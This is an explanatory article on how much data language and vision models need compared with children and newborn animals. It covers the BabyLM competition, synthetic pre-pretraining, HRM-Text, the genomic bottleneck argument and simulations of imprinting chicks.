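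The comparison is imperfect. A child can see the cup that a parent is naming, reach for it, or ask for it and get an answer. Choshen and colleagues point out that children learn by using language as well as by listening, and that they don't hear the same input over and over. On the other hand, the large models learn many languages, computer code and a great many facts, so some of their training text serves purposes that a child's input doesn't.

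BabyLM's standard collection is also only a rough match for the language a child hears. Of its 100 million words, about 28 million are speech addressed to children. The rest come from children's stories, film subtitles, a simplified Wikipedia and conversations between adults. The collection is all text, so the model doesn't have to pick out words from continuous speech.

### The competition

BabyLM's Strict track allows at most 100 million words of training text and its Strict-Small track at most 10 million. Participants may choose their own text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a round that added a collection of captioned images. In 2025 the organisers let participants use a larger model to correct or grade the learner's writing.

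The organisers test grammar, knowledge of the world and language understanding. The grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a correct sentence such as "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than an incorrect one such as "The keys is on the table". Guessing would score 50 percent. Since 2025, a separate score has measured how closely a model resembles people, for example by checking whether people take longest to read the words it gives low probability.

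The 2023 winners built on LTG-BERT, a network designed for small datasets, and the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, developed it further. An ordinary language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. GPT-BERT also learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In 2025 the organisers used GPT-BERT as a baseline alongside GPT-2, an older design trained only to predict the next token. The table gives the 2025 scores, with GPT-BERT trained equally on both objectives and allowed to use text on both sides during the tests.

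| Track | Model | Role in 2025 | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | GPT-2 | baseline | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| Strict | GPT-BERT | baseline | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Strict | Simple Diffusion | winner, language tasks | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| Strict | CLASS-IT | winner, human-likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-2 | baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-BERT | baseline | 57.3 | 13.4 |
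| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | winner, language tasks | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| Strict-Small | MoEP | winner, human-likeness | 53.2 | 31.5 |

Simple Diffusion and AMLM-Hard-Decay also learn by filling in hidden tokens, and AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the ones that are hardest for it to predict. In the Strict track, neither winner matched GPT-BERT, which won the previous year.

By 2025, some models trained on 100 million words or less did about as well on BLiMP as Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama model. On tests of understanding, they were well behind both Llama and people. They also could not learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the circuits for this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is more than a BabyLM model reads in ten passes through its text.

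The 2026 round used a different scale, which averages nine tests equally. In a public ranking of Strict-Small models on 8 September, the top score was 42.25, and the ten models that *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists were within 1.6 points of each other. An AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out the research behind the top model. Its methods included training on compact restatements of the text and hiding nearby clues so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage.

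### Objectives, passes and linguistic structure

GPT-BERT scored 57.3 after training on 10 million words, and GPT-2 scored 55.4 after training on 100 million, so a better design and training procedure more than made up for having a tenth of the text. One version of GPT-BERT spent 94 percent of its training on next-token prediction, almost like GPT-2. Tested in the same left-to-right way as GPT-2, it still scored 60.2, nearly five points higher. Letting it use the text on both sides of a gap added less than two points. This suggests that most of the gain came from the network's internal design and from training settings such as starting with short passages, rather than from the training objective.

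In 2024, entries that used more computation scored higher, partly because they made many passes over the text. Since 2025, the organisers have let a Strict model process at most a billion words, counting repeats, and a Strict-Small model 100 million, which usually means ten passes. Under this limit, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and score in either text track. The rules still allow larger models, and Choshen and colleagues note that by some estimates even these entries don't use more computation than a child's brain.

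There is less evidence for built-in knowledge about language. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), written by a participant in the 2024 round, reports that ideas from human language learning can improve a model. In 2025, participants most often tried a *curriculum*, which presents the text in a planned order, such as from simple to complex. However, curricula did not produce the best models, and few entries explicitly built in linguistic structure.

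Standard language models divide words into pieces by a fixed scheme set before training. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn the division while learning to predict text, and compares them with standard ones trained on the same 100 million words. For a GPT-2 design, learning the division raised accuracy on BLiMP from 74.7 to 78.2 percent but barely changed the average over six tests. For a design that fills in hidden tokens, it raised BLiMP accuracy from 74.0 to 78.2 percent and the average from 49.4 to 53.7 (guessing scores 42.9). The only assumption added is that words have useful parts, which the models learn to find during training.

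BabyLM has also tested whether images and conversation can substitute for more text. None of the image-trained entries beat the organisers' baselines, and none of the models with a teacher beat the best entries in the Strict track, so in 2026 the organisers merged the image and teacher tracks into the text tracks. These results are weak evidence about children, because the images were still photographs with captions, the image features the organisers supplied may have held the models back, and the models could not act on anything.

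### Rereading a fixed sample

The NanoGPT slowrun benchmark, described in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), tests how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text with no limit on passes. It uses a sample of 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and leaves computing essentially unlimited. At 1.6 tokens per word, the sample is about 60 million words, within the range estimated for a child.

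Ordinary training overfits such a sample after enough passes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that the best penalty on large weights was about 30 times the usual one. With this penalty, larger networks kept improving instead of overfitting.

They gained more by *ensembling*, which means training several networks from different random starts and averaging their predictions. The networks make some different errors, which partly cancel in the average. The researchers estimated that both methods together, with unlimited computing, would get as much out of 100 million tokens as their ordinary training got out of about 517 million. A single smaller network trained to imitate the ensemble kept 83 percent of the benefit from ensembling. These methods use no knowledge of language, but a fivefold saving in data is small compared with the 25,000-fold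 or larger gap between a child and a large model.

The value of rereading also falls as networks and datasets grow. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million weights and measured how much new text each repeat was worth. If a model reads its text r extra times, their formula makes those passes worth

R(1 − e^(−r/R))

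fresh copies of the text, where R is a ceiling that depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. For a model with 600 million weights and 12 billion tokens, their fitted values put R at about 4. Three extra passes are then worth about 2.1 fresh copies, and no number of passes is worth more than 4. The ceiling is higher when text is scarce and lower for larger models.

Replacing repeats with paraphrases improved results for the smallest models but worsened them for larger ones. A separate language model wrote the paraphrases, so the learner also benefited indirectly from that model's training text.

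### Brackets and cellular automata

Artificial data could avoid the shortage of text. In *synthetic pre-pretraining*, a network trains first on data that a short program can generate without limit, then on real text. Researchers hope the artificial data will teach habits that language also requires, such as keeping track of something mentioned much earlier. TabPFN similarly learned a useful prior from artificial tables.

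In the 2025 paper *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues used brackets. The basic rule is that every opening bracket must eventually be closed by one of the same kind. With round and square brackets, ([()][]) is valid and ([)] is not. After the first three symbols of the valid string, a network can predict that a square bracket cannot close yet, because the round one inside it is still open. English has a similar rule in "The keys that the man left on the table are missing", where "are" has to agree with "keys", not "table".

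The best version had 128 kinds of bracket and let different kinds cross, so ([)] was also valid. The network still has to keep track of which brackets are open, but not the order in which they opened. In the largest experiment, training a network with a billion weights on brackets before training it on 1.6 billion tokens of text lowered its final *perplexity* by about 2 percent. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

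Lee, Han and colleagues used neural cellular automata in their 2026 paper *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of coloured cells. At each step, every cell updates its colour based on its neighbours, using the same rule across the grid. A very simple rule might turn a cell red if the cell to its left is blue. Lee and colleagues instead used a small convolutional network with random weights as the rule, and drew a new network for each training sequence.

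Their grids had 12×12 cells in ten colours. A program converted each 2×2 block of cells into one token, so each grid became 36 tokens plus a start and an end marker. It then joined successive grids into one sequence. To predict the later grids, the network has to infer the hidden rule from the earlier ones. The program discarded rules whose patterns were static or trivial to predict, judging this by how far a standard file-compression program could shrink the sequence. Lee and colleagues reported 8.6 percent lower perplexity for a network with 400 million weights, and 5.7 percent for one with 1.6 billion.

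### The re-test of October 2026

Stern and colleagues first repeated the automaton experiment on a network with 400 million weights. They trained it on 164 million artificial tokens and about 9 billion tokens of web text, and found a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. They attribute the difference from the original 8.6 percent to details that the original paper left out.

A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and these numbers start out random. The original experiment drew them from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Stern and colleagues then changed the standard deviation to 0.02, a common choice in other models. With this change alone, the network without artificial training improved by 9 percent, more than the gain they were testing. The network with artificial training improved less, and the two ended up level. The artificial data had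 probably been compensating for a poor starting point.

This experiment did not search for the best amount of artificial data under the new setting, so Stern and colleagues ran a second one that did. They trained a network with 336 million weights on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text and tuned each method separately. The network received the artificial training in addition to the full training on text. With 50 and 100 million tokens, training on either brackets or automata lowered the error in predicting new text, even compared with the best-tuned network trained without them. With 1 billion tokens, the gain disappeared.

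Training on artificial data therefore seems to help a little when a model has about as much text as a child, but it did not improve grammar. With 50 million tokens and the starting weights that worked best for the plain network, accuracy on the grammar test BLiMP was 69.1 percent without artificial training, 69.1 percent with automata and 68.8 percent with brackets. The best automaton run at that size also used ten times as many artificial tokens as real ones.

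Training on artificial data uses computation that could have gone into reading more text or rereading the same text. Stern and colleagues therefore fixed the total number of arithmetic operations and gave 1, 5 or 10 percent of it to artificial data. On a fixed sample of 100 million tokens, all three shares made predictions worse than using all the computation for repeated passes. With unlimited text, no artificial-data method beat plain training at any of three computing limits. Artificial data also made no difference in a much larger run, in which a network with 881 million weights read 50 billion tokens.

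Their figures allow an estimate of how much the artificial data helped. They measured error in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text with the model's predictions. At the smallest computing budget with unlimited text, plain training reached 0.979, and the trend across budgets implies that a run with 5 percent less computing would have reached about 0.982. Runs that used that 5 percent on brackets or automata reached 0.983, about the same as if that computing had not been done.

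A further experiment tracked performance on the artificial task itself. The network's error on brackets or automata began to rise as soon as training switched to text. Mixing the artificial data into every batch, at 5 percent of the total, prevented this forgetting but did not reliably improve predictions of text. Forgetting the task need not mean that the network lost the habit it learned there, since training on text without brackets does nothing to maintain its ability to predict them. Stern and colleagues reply that the same thing happened with computer code, which shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary text. Still, the gains at 50 and 100 million tokens mean that something useful can survive the switch when there is little training text.

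Other researchers have had mixed results too. According to Stern and colleagues, one 2026 study reproduced the bracket gain under the original conditions, but not consistently with other languages, network sizes or ways of dividing words. Another reported better scores on some benchmarks at larger scale without claiming better predictions of text.

### Programs that a model writes for itself

People designed the brackets and automata, and their choices may not suit language. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues let a network search for its own training data. Training starts from random weights and uses no human examples, as in AlphaGo Zero.

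Two transformers train together. One, the generator, writes short programs in a tiny programming language, and the other, the learner, is trained to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. For example, the program +[.++] adds one to a counter that starts at zero, then repeatedly prints the counter and adds two, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The language can in principle express any computation, so it assumes very little about the data.

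The difficulty is deciding which programs are useful. Cowsik and colleagues compare the change that a program's output would make to the learner's weights with the changes from recent training, and give the program a high reward if the two point in similar directions. Output that the learner already predicts well gets a low reward because it produces almost no change, and noise gets one because it produces changes in unrelated directions. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would lead it to print random bytes, from which the learner would learn nothing.

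The generator wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. Cowsik and colleagues estimate that writing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds. The learner's predictions of real text, images and audio improved steadily with more computing, although it had never trained on any of them. The researchers did use some text and DNA to choose settings such as step sizes. The learner also became able to work out simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in the prompt, which the BabyLM models could not do reliably.

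Knowledge of the subject still helped when it matched the data. A learner trained on sentences from artificial grammars, which have nested phrases as language does, predicted text and code better than the self-play learner but did much worse on images, music and speech.

Cowsik and colleagues also tested self-play as pre-pretraining. They trained a network with 24 million weights on real data until it stopped improving, starting from either random weights or the self-play weights. With the self-play start, the network needed 35 percent fewer tokens on sounds (320 million instead of 496 million, counting repeats) and 28 percent fewer on images. It also stayed ahead throughout training on text, but all the gaps had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

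This agrees with Stern and colleagues' results for extra computing and small datasets. It does not contradict their results at equal computing, because Cowsik and colleagues did not count the computing used for self-play. Their runs used about 34 billion self-generated tokens, while the text collection for the second stage held 255 million. They argue that self-play needs to be run only once, since the same weights served for text, images and sounds. Their largest network is also far smaller than the 336 million weights that Stern and colleagues used, so it is not yet known whether the benefit lasts at ordinary sizes.

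### HRM-Text and its teachers

Wang and colleagues, at Sapient Intelligence and MIT, report a much larger saving in training data. Their model, HRM-Text, has a billion weights and was trained in under two days for about $1,500. It matched several open models of two to seven billion weights on many benchmarks, and they claim that it used up to 900 times fewer training tokens. That figure is 36 trillion, the number of tokens used to train Qwen3.5 2B, divided by the 40 billion distinct tokens in HRM-Text's training set. HRM-Text was trained on 60 billion tokens counting repeats, which makes the ratio 600.

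Some of the difference comes from built-in structure. A fast module processes the text three times for each update of a slower one, and the whole cycle runs twice, so the network does more computation with the same weights. Brain regions that work at different speeds inspired the design.

The training objective matters too. HRM-Text trains on questions paired with answers, never on raw web pages, and only errors in the answers count. The network can also read the whole question in both directions before answering. Wang and colleagues added these changes one at a time, using the same amount of computing each time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

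| Model | What training predicts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 billion weights | questions and answers | 40.6 | 48.4 |
| Transformer, 1 billion weights | answers only | 47.7 | 69.8 |
| Transformer, 1 billion weights | answers only, question read in both directions | 53.2 | 75.1 |
| HRM-Text, 1 billion weights | answers only, question read in both directions | 60.7 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 9 trillion tokens, mostly raw text | 58.0 | 77.7 |

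A plain transformer trained on Wang and colleagues' question-and-answer data came within three points of Llama 3.2 on GSM8K. The new architecture then added about nine points. Most of the reduction in training data would therefore remain without the new architecture, and depends on the kind of data and the training objective.

Much of that data came from larger models. Wang and colleagues mark several sources as synthetic, including 21.7 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia articles and most of the mathematics. NVIDIA produced one of the mathematics sets, OpenMathInstruct-2, with the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. AceReason and OpenThoughts2 contain answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues kept these answers but deleted the long reasoning before each one.

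The count of 40 billion tokens leaves out the text that the larger models were trained on before they generated this material. SimpleFold similarly trained on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. Under BabyLM's rules, a teacher's training text counts toward a model's total if the model learns from the teacher's probabilities, but if the model trains on sentences generated by an approved teacher, only those sentences count.

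Not all of HRM-Text's data came from models, however. Before sampling, 139 of its 177 billion tokens came from a group of sources made up mainly of FLAN and Tasksource, which turn existing research datasets into instructions. These help in a different way, because FLAN includes practice questions from some of the benchmarks used to test the model, such as DROP and BoolQ. Wang and colleagues checked for leaked test questions and found a possible effect only on DROP, where the model still scored 81.1 on questions with no overlap. But HRM-Text still had the advantage of more practice in the tests' format than models trained mostly on raw text.

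The experiments varied the architecture and the training objective but not the data sources, so they don't show how much worse HRM-Text would do without its model-written data. Its weakest results were on tests of broad knowledge, and Wang and colleagues agree that factual coverage depends more on the amount of text. Even without counting the text used to train the models that wrote some of its data, HRM-Text's 40 billion tokens are about 250 times a child's share.

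## Newborn chicks and infants: how much data animals need

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, but a child's brain doesn't start with random weights. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that this initial structure matters more than any clever learning method. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that evolution has wired the brain so that the remaining learning is fast.

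A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Learning from labelled examples is far too slow to explain these abilities. One system that answers questions about images needed more than ten million labelled examples, and a child who asked one question every second, day and night, would take almost four months to get ten million answers.

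Many AI researchers think that children learn mainly from unlabelled experience. Zador accepts that this may play a part, but doubts that it is the full explanation, because some animals function well after about a day of life. Innate wiring and learning also work together. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they still have to learn to recognise individual faces.

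### What a genome can hold

Evolution can pass on wiring only through the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so recording whether each possible pair is connected takes 302² = 91,204 bits, which fits easily in its genome of about 200 million bits. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 1,000 connections each. Identifying the target of each connection takes about 37 bits, so listing all 10^14 connections takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. Even if it did nothing except list connections, it would be too small by a factor of about 600,000.

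Zador concludes that the genome must hold rules for wiring. The single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Convolution is similar, since one small filter and the instruction to repeat it replace millions of separate weights.

Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and suggests that it may be useful, because a genome too small to record details has to record general regularities. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so ours could have evolved to be longer. This is weak evidence, since a longer genome need not contain more wiring instructions.

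### Compressing a network's starting weights

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on artificial networks. The researchers gave each unit in an ordinary network a label of ten binary digits. A much smaller network, representing the genome, takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the large network's starting weights.

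The researchers trained the small network by repeating a cycle. They trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used it to generate a new large network. The table shows how well the generated networks did before any training of their own. A network with random weights would score 10 percent on either task.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy at the start (%) | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network (%) |
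|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94 | 98 |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76 | 89 |

So a small genome can specify a competent network. The experiments give less support to Zador's other claim, that innate wiring makes learning fast. On CIFAR-10, the generated networks started ahead but then followed the same learning curve as networks with random weights, just from a later point.

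The generated networks gave mixed results on new tasks. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, a network with only its first layer generated from the small network reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly. Generating the last two layers this way slowed learning. General features such as edges seem to survive compression well, while later layers hold knowledge specific to the old task.

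Compression also changed what networks learned in a simulation of a running cheetah. Ordinary networks often found odd solutions such as sliding on the animal's back, while compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a related effect in networks that learn a series of tasks. Weights generated through a bottleneck kept a simple structure throughout, while directly learned weights were more complex for the most recent tasks. This simplicity does not necessarily mean better generalisation.

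The networks still needed data. The digit experiment ran for 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or five million presentations drawn from a set of 60,000. The method also writes what each large network learns directly back into the small one, whereas animals can't write what they learn into their genes, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge.

### Chicks that saw one object

To find out how much an animal learns from experience, a researcher has to control everything it sees from birth. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that this isn't possible with monkeys, rats and pigeons because they need a parent at first. But chicks can walk on their first day and can live alone.

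In 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one that rocked back and forth on a screen, turning through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on such an object, so they come to prefer it and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object.

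The task was hard because the unfamiliar object always appeared from the viewpoint the chick knew. Pixel by pixel, it usually looked more like what the chick had seen that week than the familiar object did from a new viewpoint. Even so, 87 percent of the chicks recognised their object across the new views, and Wood concluded that the newborn brain has powerful object recognition built in.

Chicks' ability to recognize objects depends on the kind of visual experience they get. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, chicks learned to recognize an object from new viewpoints after seeing only three images of it, 15 degrees apart. But in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with line drawings still recognized objects no better than chance after more than 100 hours.

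### The same chamber in a game engine

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) tested whether a vision transformer, which normally needs very large image sets, could learn the task from what a chick sees. The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a game engine and moved a virtual chick around it. A camera on the chick's head recorded ten 64×64-pixel images a second. They collected 80,000 images, about two and a quarter hours of viewing, for each of the four versions of Wood's experiment.

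They then trained transformers with 5.8, 16.9, 36.4 and 59.4 million weights from random starts, without labels. The teaching signal was closeness in time. The network turns image t into a list of numbers, and training reduces

−log[(e^(s(t,t+1)/τ) + e^(s(t,t+2)/τ)) / Σ_k e^(s(t,k)/τ)],

where s(t,k) measures how similar the lists for images t and k are, the sum covers the other images in the batch, and τ is 0.5. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the next two images and 0.1 to ten unrelated ones. The loss is then 0.70. If the similarity to the unrelated images falls to −0.5, the loss drops to 0.27. Training therefore pulls together views that occur within 300 milliseconds of each other and pushes the rest apart. As the object is usually the same from one moment to the next, the network learns to give its different views similar lists.

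To test each network, Pandey and colleagues froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on its outputs to tell the two objects apart. When the classifier was trained on 11 viewpoint ranges and tested on the twelfth, all four transformers did as well as the chicks or better, though the smallest scored lower than the other three. When it was trained on one range and tested on the other 11, the transformers matched the chicks. Accuracy rose as the training set grew from zero to 1,250, 10,000 and 80,000 images, and the larger transformers needed no more images than the smaller ones. A convolutional network trained with the same teaching signal scored 7.3 percent higher than the transformers.

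The classifier trained on 11,000 labelled images showing both objects, whereas a chick got no labels and saw the second object only in the tests. Pandey and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test without labels, measuring whether a network could reconstruct the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. It did so in 62.1 percent of cases, against 50 percent by chance. This test is closer to what a chick does, but the score is much less impressive than the classifier's.

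In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) separated the contributions of wiring and learning. Convolutional networks with random weights scored 60.1 percent at ten layers and 76.1 percent at 34 layers when paired with the labelled classifier. The best training method raised the ten-layer network to 88.9 percent but added only 4.2 points to the 34-layer one, so built-in structure and learning partly substituted for each other. Transformers and convolutional networks that used time-based learning mostly had trouble with the same viewpoints as the chicks. The team, which included Wood, withdrew the 2013 conclusion because innate object recognition was no longer needed to explain the chicks' behaviour. The simulations can't rule out innate recognition, because a brain may be born with an ability that it could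 also have learned.

The 2024 paper estimates that an animal takes in about ten images a second, or three million in its first week if it sleeps half the time. The networks trained on far fewer images, 80,000, but went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations. They therefore needed less variety than the chicks had, but probably at least as much practice.

### What the simulation still assumes

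The result counts against the claim that a learner without convolution needs far more data than an animal, at least for this task, but it doesn't show that a learner can do without assumptions. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) made this clear in *Computational origins of shape perception* by changing the virtual chick's experience. They trained networks on 80,000 images from a chamber with one object and tested whether the networks grouped new objects by shape or by colour. Untrained transformers grouped them by colour, but after training, all but the smallest grouped them by shape.

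Shuffling the images prevented this in both transformers and convolutional networks, because images seen close together in time no longer tended to show the same object. Chicks also seem to rely on this closeness in time. According to the 2024 paper, they form distorted memories of objects that move too quickly.

The virtual chick's movements also affected learning. The researchers programmed it to walk to random places with its eyes on the object, then turn its head in every direction. Without the head movements, or when the chick jumped from place to place, the convolutional networks still learned shape, but the transformers learned it only partly at best. This agrees with the results on photographs, where built-in structure helped most when the data were limited, although here the data lacked varied views.

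When the transformers in the shape study trained on video from people's head cameras, they learned shape only if the researchers also randomly changed or removed the colours. Pandey and colleagues then replaced these alterations with a simple artificial retina that, like the human eye, detects colour only near the centre of gaze, and the networks still learned shape. The structure of the eye may therefore provide some of the knowledge that engineers supply through data augmentation.

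The task is narrow, with two objects in a bare room, and a network could pass by recognising parts of an object instead of its whole shape. The images also only roughly match what reaches a chick's brain, because they leave out the chick's body and its activity before hatching, when the retina produces waves of signals without light. Pandey and colleagues speculate that such waves could train a general learner to develop local filters, much as Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected network did on images with sharp edges. If so, an animal is pretrained on signals from its own retina before it sees anything.

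An earlier experiment shows how much the programmed movements may have helped. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 312 simulated agents in the same kind of chamber and let them choose their own movements. Each agent had a small convolutional network and learned over a million time steps, with rewards for finding novel input. All the chicks learned to prefer the imprinted object to a blank screen, but only 37 percent of the agents did, and 5 percent recognised it from new views. Another 21 percent preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like their training images.

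Motivation is more likely than vision to have been the main obstacle, since similar convolutional networks had learned to recognise the object from recorded images. A reward for novelty gives an agent little reason to stay with one familiar object. Chicks stay close without any reward from the experimenter, which suggests that they evolved the drive that gives them useful data.

### One child's head camera

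Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, applied a similar method to words. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. The video provided about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from parents. They trained a model to match each utterance with the frames that accompanied it rather than with other frames, so it again learned from what occurred close together in time.

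In the main test, the network received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture from four frames of the child's video. It was right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On photographs of objects it had never seen, shown against a plain background, the score fell to 34.7 percent.

The amount of data is realistic, even small, but the achievement is small too. The test covered 22 categories, and matching a word to a picture is far short of speaking. The network also had a convolutional image processor, first trained on the child's video without words, so the result is little evidence about learners without built-in structure. The camera recorded what this child turned to look at, so the child's innate interests, like the chick's, had already done some of the work of choosing good examples.

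### Whether to count evolution as training data

If evolution counts as training, animals have had far more data than any network. Evolution has drawn on quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Zador describes two nested loops, in which evolution adjusts the genome over generations and learning adjusts the brain within one life. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both loops, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes evolution as a lossy compression of ancestral experience into the genome.

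But adding up everything those ancestors saw would overstate their contribution. A chick may take in three million images in a week, but natural selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves. Whatever evolution passes on must also fit in the genome. The inheritance is therefore better measured in bits than in images, and by that measure it is limited but not negligible. The small network that generated the 94-percent digit reader has 1,973 weights. At 32 bits each, they would take up about one part in 95,000 of the human genome's capacity, which leaves room for many innate skills of that size.

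Whether to count what a learner inherits depends on the comparison. When the question is how much new data a learner needs, a pretrained network is the right comparison for an animal, since both start with something learned earlier. The transformers in the chick study started from random weights, which makes their success more striking. But they also inherited choices made by people, who picked the teaching signal and the virtual chick's movements and took many of the training settings from earlier studies. The count of 80,000 images includes none of this.

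Evolution can explain only part of the gap between children and language models. A baby can learn whichever language the people around it speak, so the genome can't contain the vocabulary of any particular language. Zador suggests that it could still supply circuits that make grammar and words easier to learn, but Shuvaev and colleagues note that how much it does so in humans is still hotly debated.
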